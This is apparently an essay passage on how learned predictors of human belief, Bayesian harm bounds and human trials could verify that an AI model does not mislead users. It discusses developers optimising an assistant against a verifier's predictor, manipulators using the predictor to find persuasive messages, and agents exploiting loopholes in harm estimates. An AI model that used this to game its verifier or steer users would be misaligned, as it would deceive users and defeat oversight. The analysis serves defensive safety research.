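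Differences between a network and a person are easiest to see in vision, because both can respond to exactly the same optimised input. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a network confidently label an elephant as a clock. A person looking at the same picture sees an elephant, perhaps with some faint noise. If a safety argument used the network as its model of a human, the prediction of what people see in such pictures would be almost entirely wrong.

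Adversarial changes to images have a slight effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two differently altered copies of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph often showed something else, so its real subject gave no reason to prefer either copy. People could look for as long as they liked. In three such experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people picked the copy that networks rated as more cat-like more often than chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the margin above chance all lay between 3 and 7 percentage points.

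The effect grew as the maximum colour change rose from 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. It also tended to be larger for the images that most affected a network the researchers had not used to create them. The network's errors therefore contained some information about human vision.

These experiments were designed to detect a weak influence and do not measure how often the changes would mislead someone in ordinary life. A participant who thinks both copies plainly show a vase must still choose which looks more like a cat, so their answer reveals a slight preference even if they never saw a cat.

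Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could agree with networks about fooling images, but Veerabadran and colleagues report an objection by Dujmović and colleagues that the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the experiment. That design includes the response options. In the first experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people briefly saw an altered picture, of a dog for example, and had to answer "dog" or "cat". They made more errors than with a control image, but without a third option, an answer of "cat" might mean only that the dog had become harder to recognise. The researchers addressed this in a later experiment by altering two copies of a picture towards different categories.

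A verifier who checks a predictor of persuasion faces the same choice of design. Readers asked which of two messages makes coverage sound more likely may agree with the predictor quite often. But the insurance requirement concerns how likely readers think coverage is, and agreement on the comparison does not show that the predictor gets this right.

### What partial transfer is worth

In nearly all these studies, people moved in the direction the model had predicted, so a predictor is still informative after someone has optimised against it. But the share of the predicted effect that carried over to people was about three quarters for the two squares and very small for the images. A verifier could not take a correction from either case and apply it to messages about insurance.

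Partial transfer helps a manipulator more than a verifier. A manipulator needs only some inputs that work and can discard the rest, while a verifier needs the predictor to be right, within a margin, about every allowed message. If only half of the messages a predictor rates as persuasive actually persuade people, the predictor would still be very useful to a manipulator but nearly useless to a verifier.

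These researchers searched for inputs with a large predicted effect, which tends to turn up overestimates, as it may have done with the two squares. But the errors that threaten a safety argument are underestimates, and none of these experiments rewarded an adversary for finding them. The nearest thing to a test is the comparison with the Q-learner, where the human model happened to underestimate people's actual behaviour by about 15 points.

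A direct test would be to train an AI to influence people as much as possible while keeping the predictor's estimate of that influence low. This would be more informative than another score on held-out data, but it would mean deliberately trying to manipulate the participants, and more realistic manipulation would be harder to justify.

### Should anyone publish such a model?

A predictor that is accurate enough to verify an assistant is also accurate enough to steer its users. Suppose that, for every allowed message m, the forecast f(m) is within ε of the belief b(m) that people actually form. Let m₁ be the message with the highest forecast and m₂ the message that really is the most persuasive. Then

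b(m₁) ≥ f(m₁) − ε ≥ f(m₂) − ε ≥ b(m₂) − 2ε.

With ε = 0.04, anyone who has the predictor can find a message within 0.08 of the most persuasive one without testing any on people. The insurance guarantee only requires ruling out underestimates, not overestimates. A predictor that overestimated different messages by different amounts would therefore be safer to publish, because its ranking would reveal less about which messages are most persuasive, but it would also reject more honest messages.

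Researchers who have built models of this kind differ in what they recommend. Musaffar and colleagues published and open-sourced the details of their attack, arguing that its limitations make it largely ineffective in the real world and that openness helps others design defences. The attack does depend on knowing quickly who was right, which is easy in trivia but rare elsewhere. Li and Yin emphasise securing the data from people's interactions with AI, to prevent misuse of models fitted to it. Their results support this, since a few dozen participants per task were enough to fit their models. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli and Nock worked, advises organisations in its announcement to learn what these technologies can and cannot do and to be aware of the risks as well as the rewards.

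Publishing this research can also help people defend against manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted recurrent networks with four hidden units to people's choices to detect when someone is using rewards to steer them. Each network has a point at which a person's preference settles when choices go unrewarded. Under adversarial rewards, this point moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds (a probability of about 0.44 to 0.75). An auditor could fit such a network to a user's records and flag any preference that drifts outside the normal range.

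George and colleagues report that a person's settling point before any manipulation predicts how susceptible they will be to it, with a correlation of −0.60. They propose using this to identify people at risk in advance, but a manipulator could use the same calculation to choose targets.

Keeping the predictor secret offers limited protection against people who can manage without it, as the qualitative entry in the competition did. Secrecy matters more against the AI system under test, because a developer with a copy of the verifier's predictor could optimise an assistant against it. Without a copy, the developer would have to learn from repeated pass or fail results, which the verifier can ration. But secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can look for the predictor's errors, so people have to take a guarantee that depends on it more on trust.

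The case for open release seems strongest for small models of laboratory tasks, where the potential harm is slight and other researchers can check the findings. Centaur, which its developers released openly, is much broader but was trained mostly on button presses. The case is weakest for a predictor fitted to many users' responses to a real assistant's messages. For that model, it seems better to give independent auditors access and keep the parameters and conversations private, even though this leaves the developer with a tool for persuading its own customers.

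## How could a learned predictor be used in a safety argument?

A developer who keeps a predictor private still has to decide how much of the safety argument should depend on it. The three-step argument requires that the predictor never underestimate a user's belief by more than a stated margin, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that. Other arguments rely on weaker assumptions about the predictor, and some remain valid even when it is wrong.

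### A search tool

The least demanding use of a predictor is to find messages worth testing. A verifier runs it on many messages, picks those whose forecasts most exceed the warranted belief, and tests them on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same procedure in behavioural science as "simulate-then-validate", where researchers try many study designs on simulated participants and run only the most promising ones on people.

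A learned predictor can be used to choose which messages to test on people. Any violation that people confirm is real, even if the predictor is inaccurate. Suppose 50 of 5,000 approved messages break the limit, and the predictor flags 40 of them along with 495 harmless ones. About 7.5 per cent of the flagged messages are then violations, so testing 100 of them would find seven or eight on average. Testing 100 messages chosen at random from the 5,000 would find one on average.

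A clean result does not prove that there are no violations, because the ten that the predictor missed are never tested. If the developer has optimised the assistant against the predictor, the predictor may miss almost all of the assistant's violations. Testing a random sample of the unflagged messages would give some evidence about them, but that evidence would come from the sampling, not the predictor.

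False alarms are also a problem because each one uses up participants. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues in which language models produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. They also cite work by Manning and colleagues, in which simulated participants matched the direction of 10 of 12 effects but failed on two of the smaller ones. A search of this kind will therefore probably find large violations more reliably than marginal ones.

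OpenAI has used simulated people in roughly this way. Its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 includes a test called MakeMePay, in which one language model plays a con artist trying to get money from a second model, which plays the target. A high score is a good reason to run a study with people, but a low score is harder to interpret because the simulated target may resist approaches that would work on a person.

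### Several human models

A verifier could also run several human models, some Bayesian and some learned, and let the worst forecast decide. If f₁(m), f₂(m) and so on are the beliefs they forecast after message m, the message passes only if

max(f₁(m), f₂(m), …) − b* ≤ 0.10 − ε,

where b* is the warranted belief and ε the safety margin. This guarantees the requirement if, for every message, at least one of the models underestimates the user's belief by no more than ε. It can be a different model for each message, so no single model has to be accurate everywhere.

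This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Every message from the earlier assistant pushes belief 0.20 too high. If a predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, and there is no further margin, the assistant needs about 111 drafts for an even chance that one passes. If drafts must also pass a second, equally accurate predictor whose errors are independent of the first one's, the assistant needs about 18,000. If the two predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it needs only about 215.

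Two networks that started from the same language model and learned from the same experiments probably have highly correlated errors. Pairing a network with a Bayesian observer is more promising because they err in different ways. But the observer doesn't help with messages that mislead only by their tone, so the assistant again needs 111 drafts for those.

Adding models also increases the number of honest messages rejected. Suppose a message pushes belief 0.05 too high, which the requirement allows. One predictor of this accuracy rejects it 11 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten independent predictors rejects it 67 per cent of the time. A verifier who keeps adding models will eventually approve very little, and the developer will want some of them removed. A rule for deciding which models count would need to be fixed in advance.

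### Staying near a Bayesian model

A hybrid can follow a Bayesian model where data are scarce and depart from it where people have clearly behaved differently. Distillation followed by fine-tuning does this loosely. A simple formula does it explicitly:

forecast = (n × average observed belief + k × Bayesian forecast) / (n + k),

where n is the number of people who have read messages of this type and k sets how much evidence a departure requires. Suppose k is 50, the Bayesian forecast for an enthusiastic paraphrase is 0.43, and 200 readers of such paraphrases averaged 0.60. The hybrid forecasts 0.57. With no readers, it forecasts 0.43.

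Falling back on the Bayesian forecast for unfamiliar messages gives no guarantee about people's judgments, but it lets an auditor know what the model will predict. A network's forecast for such messages could be almost anything. The approach assumes that the Bayesian forecast is a safe fallback, which is false for the enthusiastic paraphrase. Until someone collects data on messages like that one, the hybrid will fail on them just as the observer does.

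It seems safer to fall back on a pessimistic forecast. Suppose the formula starts every type of message at 0.90 instead of at the Bayesian forecast, so that any untested type fails. If readers of an honest quotation average 0.43, the forecast drops to the limit of 0.53 after 185 readers, and the quotation passes. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to pay for the readers. It still assumes that messages of one type have similar effects, and a developer who defines the types could group a slanted paraphrase with the honest ones.

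### Retraining on the assistant's own messages

In all these arrangements the predictor's data may not resemble what the assistant sends. One remedy is to let an adversary choose the data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat the training of a simulator as a game. One player chooses the simulator, M̂, and the other chooses a policy, π, which is a rule for selecting actions. Write V(π, M) for the average total reward that π earns in the real world M, and V(π, M̂) for what it earns in the simulator. The simulator player tries to minimise, and the policy player to maximise, the gap

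|V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|.

In the insurance case, the simulator is the predictor, a policy is a way of choosing messages, and the reward is the excess belief the messages produce. The adversary looks for a way of writing that makes the predictor's estimates far too high or far too low.

Searching through all policies for the worst one sounds hopeless, but Dann and colleagues show that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem can stand in for it. They give the adversary a reward at each step equal to the simulator's error at that step. The highest total that any policy can earn in this way, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the gap. The procedure then repeats four steps:

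1. Collect real responses to the adversary's current choices.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to tell real responses from simulated ones, which locates the simulator's errors.
3. Retrain the simulator to reduce those errors.
4. Retrain the adversary to seek out the errors that remain.

Their guarantee for the simulator averaged over all rounds is

largest gap ≤ γ · L · κ · (J + e).

J is the average error the critic finds on the collected data, and e allows for errors the critic cannot detect. γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. L limits how sharply future reward can change when the situation changes slightly. κ is the coverage constant, which means no situation may be more than κ times as common under any permitted policy as in the data.

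The coverage constant plays the same role as the ratio W in the earlier bound on distribution shift. There, W was 10 because favourable paraphrases made up a tenth of the training messages. If the adversary's choices raise that share to half, W falls to 2 and, with the same average error, the bound falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet. Dann and colleagues state that it does not hold if the data do not cover the situations an adversary will visit, and such coverage is difficult because the number of possible conversations is enormous. The smoothness condition is plausible for a robot's position but doubtful for text, where adding "not" to a clause reverses its meaning. The method also requires collecting real responses throughout training, so people would have to be shown messages that the adversary expects the predictor to misjudge. Even if all the conditions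 hold, individual messages can still break the limit because the guarantee concerns an average over conversations.

A separate theorem shows that the repeated game converges if both players learn well enough. The theorem requires the payoff to be convex in the simulator, meaning that the error of a blend of two simulators is never larger than the average of their errors. Convexity holds for probability distributions but generally not for the parameters of a neural network, so the full proof does not apply to the practical algorithm.

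Dann and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as a hopping robot, not on people. Across five tasks, it reduced the error in difficult situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Part of this gain comes from better data, because the comparison model learned only from data in which those situations were rare. On one task, a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in difficult situations fell by more than half. A verifier who judged simulators by average accuracy would therefore have chosen the comparison model, despite its larger errors in difficult situations.

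In a harder test, they trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators and then ran them in the original environments. Policies from the adversarially trained simulators came close to the best possible result on all four tasks, while policies from ordinary simulators failed on three. But each simulator had used a million steps of real experience, and no one is likely to collect a million human responses to deliberately misleading messages. A predictor of people could realistically get only a few rounds of retraining, and Gao and colleagues expected the benefits of those rounds to diminish quickly.

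### Bounding harm over many theories

Rather than retrain a single predictor, a verifier could keep many theories of how people respond and estimate how much harm the plausible ones predict. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for AI systems in general. In this approach the verifier uses Bayes' rule to weigh theories about the user, whereas the observer model assumes that the user reasons by Bayes' rule. The theories need not describe a rational person, and some could be neural networks.

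Bengio and colleagues explain the approach by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one with the true theory may be outvoted. Relying on the highest prediction of harm is safe, since the true theory cannot predict more. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method considers only those with enough support from the data.

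Here is an example with three theories about an enthusiastic message, where harm means that the user's belief goes over the limit.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Readers ignore tone | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Tone has a moderate effect | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Tone has a strong effect | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is a 5 per cent probability of harm, so a verifier that used this average with a threshold of 10 per cent would approve the message. Bengio and colleagues instead go through the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 30 per cent. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and gives a bound of 90 per cent. Both bounds exceed the threshold, so the verifier rejects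 the message in either case.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every point in time. The highest prediction on the list is then at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds even when the data are not independent samples, which matters because an assistant's earlier messages affect what it observes later. (For independent samples they have a simpler rule, but it becomes reliable only after some number of observations that the theorem does not specify.)

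The safety argument works only if the true theory had some prior probability. Nobody has written down the true theory of how people read insurance advice, and the Bayesian model of the number game shows that even thousands of reasonable hypotheses can predict people badly. Adding theories makes it more likely that one is right or nearly right, but it also lowers the prior probability of each. If δ = 0.05 and all theories are equally likely, α must be below about 0.017 with three theories and below 0.00000005 with a million. A list of a million theories will also nearly always include one that predicts disaster.

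An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this trade-off on a small scale. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely initially, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the safeguard rejected few actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the safeguard usually underestimated the danger at the larger values of α.

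Two further problems apply directly to persuasion. First, as long as the records are correct, a theory of when harm happens and a theory of when harm gets recorded make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises with reported beliefs, which can differ from actual beliefs. Second, in practice a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities of the theories. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in this estimate, so the method is still vulnerable to optimisation against a predictor.

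### Trials on people

The most direct evidence comes from giving the assistant to people and measuring what they believe afterwards. Such a trial can support a guarantee without a model of human judgment, provided that nobody changes the assistant's model, instructions or tools between the trial and deployment, participants are drawn at random from the intended users, and the assistant behaves in the trial as it will later.

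Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary sample size without any assumption about how beliefs vary. If n people respond independently on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that their average differs from the true average by t or more is at most

2·exp(−2nt²).

For a margin of error t = 0.05 and a 1 per cent probability of exceeding it, the number of participants n must be at least ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060. If their average belief is no more than 0.05 above the warranted belief, the verifier can be 99 per cent confident that the true average excess is at most 0.10. Measuring an effect against a control group takes about 2,120 people in each group, because both averages are uncertain.

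To make the same claim about many messages at once, the verifier divides the 1 per cent among them. The table assumes that each person reads one message.

| Messages that must all hold at once | People per message | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 1,520 | 15,200 |
| 50 | 1,840 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,440 | 2.4 million |

The number per message grows slowly, so the total is nearly proportional to the number of messages. The same division applies if a developer may submit ten versions of an assistant and all ten verdicts must be right. Unlike a predictor's score, this protects against repeated attempts, because each trial uses new participants.

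These figures are conservative. If beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.25, the usual normal approximation would require about 170 people for one message instead of 1,060, though its 1 per cent error rate would only be approximate. One person could also read several messages if the earlier ones did not affect their response to the later ones, but they probably would if all the messages concerned the same plan.

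An assistant that writes freely has too many possible messages to test individually. Having about 1,060 people each hold a normal conversation with it would establish the average excess over the conversations it actually produces. This guarantee is useful but much weaker than the original requirement, which covers every message and every user.

### Making a trial smaller

Replacing the participants with simulated ones would be cheaper, but the guarantee would then depend on the predictor again. Hullman and colleagues explain that even a very accurate simulation can give the wrong answer if its errors are related to what the study compares. They cite an example by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but 95 per cent confidence intervals based on its labels instead of human ones contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Ruling this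 out requires knowing that the errors don't change the quantity of interest, and a researcher who knew that would have little need for the simulation.

Prediction-powered inference uses simulated people without trusting them. In the version that Hullman and colleagues describe, the estimate of an average is

(average of real responses) − λ × (average forecast for the real participants − average forecast for many simulated ones).

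The estimate depends on the forecasts only through their difference, so a constant bias cancels. Suppose the participants' beliefs average 0.50, and the predictor forecasts 0.44 for them and 0.46 for 100,000 simulated users who match the whole user population. The trial seems to have recruited slightly less persuadable people than usual, and with λ = 0.5 the estimate rises to 0.51. The predictor's forecast for the participants is 0.06 too low, but this doesn't affect the estimate if the forecast for the simulated users is too low by the same amount.

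*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that its method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower. The simulated users' characteristics must come from the same population as the participants', and the predictor must not have been trained on the trial's own data. In general, the confidence level is approximate and gets closer to exact as the sample grows, so the method does not simply replace Hoeffding's inequality.

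The original method set λ to 1. *PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can then make the intervals wider than the human data alone would give. Suppose predictions vary as much as real responses do and correlate with them at 0.2. With λ = 1 and unlimited simulated users, the trial would need 60 per cent more people to match the precision of using only human data. The later method avoids this by adjusting λ to the quality of the predictions.

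With the best λ and unlimited simulated users, the number of participants needed falls to a fraction 1 − r² of the original, where r is the correlation between forecasts and responses among people who read the same message. The digital twins of Peng and colleagues had an average r of about 0.20, which would save 4 per cent, or some 40 people out of 1,060. Halving the trial would take an r of 0.71. (The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found is not relevant here, because it compares effects across experiments and not individuals within one.)

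Savings in practice have also been small. Hullman and colleagues report a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. In another case, based on two large social surveys with 100 human responses, the gain reached 14 per cent. A researcher can also estimate how useful a predictor is before using it. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring how many human responses an ordinary algorithm would have to learn from to predict as well as the language model. If that number is 50, the language model adds little to a trial that will recruit a thousand people.

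A predictor can save far more by choosing what to test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate messages and uses the predictor to select the 50 that seem safest and most useful. Testing these takes about 92,000 people instead of 2.4 million, and the assistant may then send only the messages that pass. If the predictor chose badly, more messages fail and the developer has wasted some money, but users are no less safe, because the trial checked every message that remains. This seems to be the best use of a learned predictor when a product can work with a fixed list of messages, but it doesn't help when the assistant has to write its own answers.

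### What a trial misses

An average can hide a few people who are badly misled. If one user in a thousand ends up 0.50 above the warranted belief, the average rises by only 0.0005, and a trial of 1,060 people has a 35 per cent chance of including no such user. If the trial finds nobody over the limit, the verifier can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 0.43 per cent of users are over it, which still allows about 4,300 people in a product with a million users. A predictor could suggest which kinds of people to recruit in larger numbers, although digital twins tend to miss these users.

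Trials are also short. A trial that measures belief after a single conversation cannot show what happens when someone has relied on the assistant for a year. A year-long trial would help, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time it ends, and the guarantee covers only the version tested.

An assistant's users may change even if the assistant stays frozen. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator whose simulator was accurate when built but may since have become outdated. The operator can update the simulator with data from normal operation, but those data cover only the actions the operator takes. A shopkeeper who always sells out of the usual order never learns whether a larger one would have sold. Similarly, an assistant that sends only plain quotations produces no data on how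 people would now respond to a paraphrase. If that response has changed, a predictor updated from the assistant's conversations will keep its old forecast, and a developer who relies on that forecast to approve paraphrases will be using outdated evidence.

Parikh and colleagues compare this passive updating with experiments in which the operator sets aside a random sample for a fixed period and tries other actions on it. Experiments are worth the harm they may cause when the change affects actions that nobody currently takes, or when it continues too fast for passive updating to keep up. To limit the harm, the operator caps the expected loss calculated by the simulator. This cap reliably limits the real loss if nothing has changed since the simulator was built. If people have become easier to mislead, the simulator may underestimate how much the experiment harms them, so someone has to monitor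 the participants' actual beliefs and be ready to stop the experiment.
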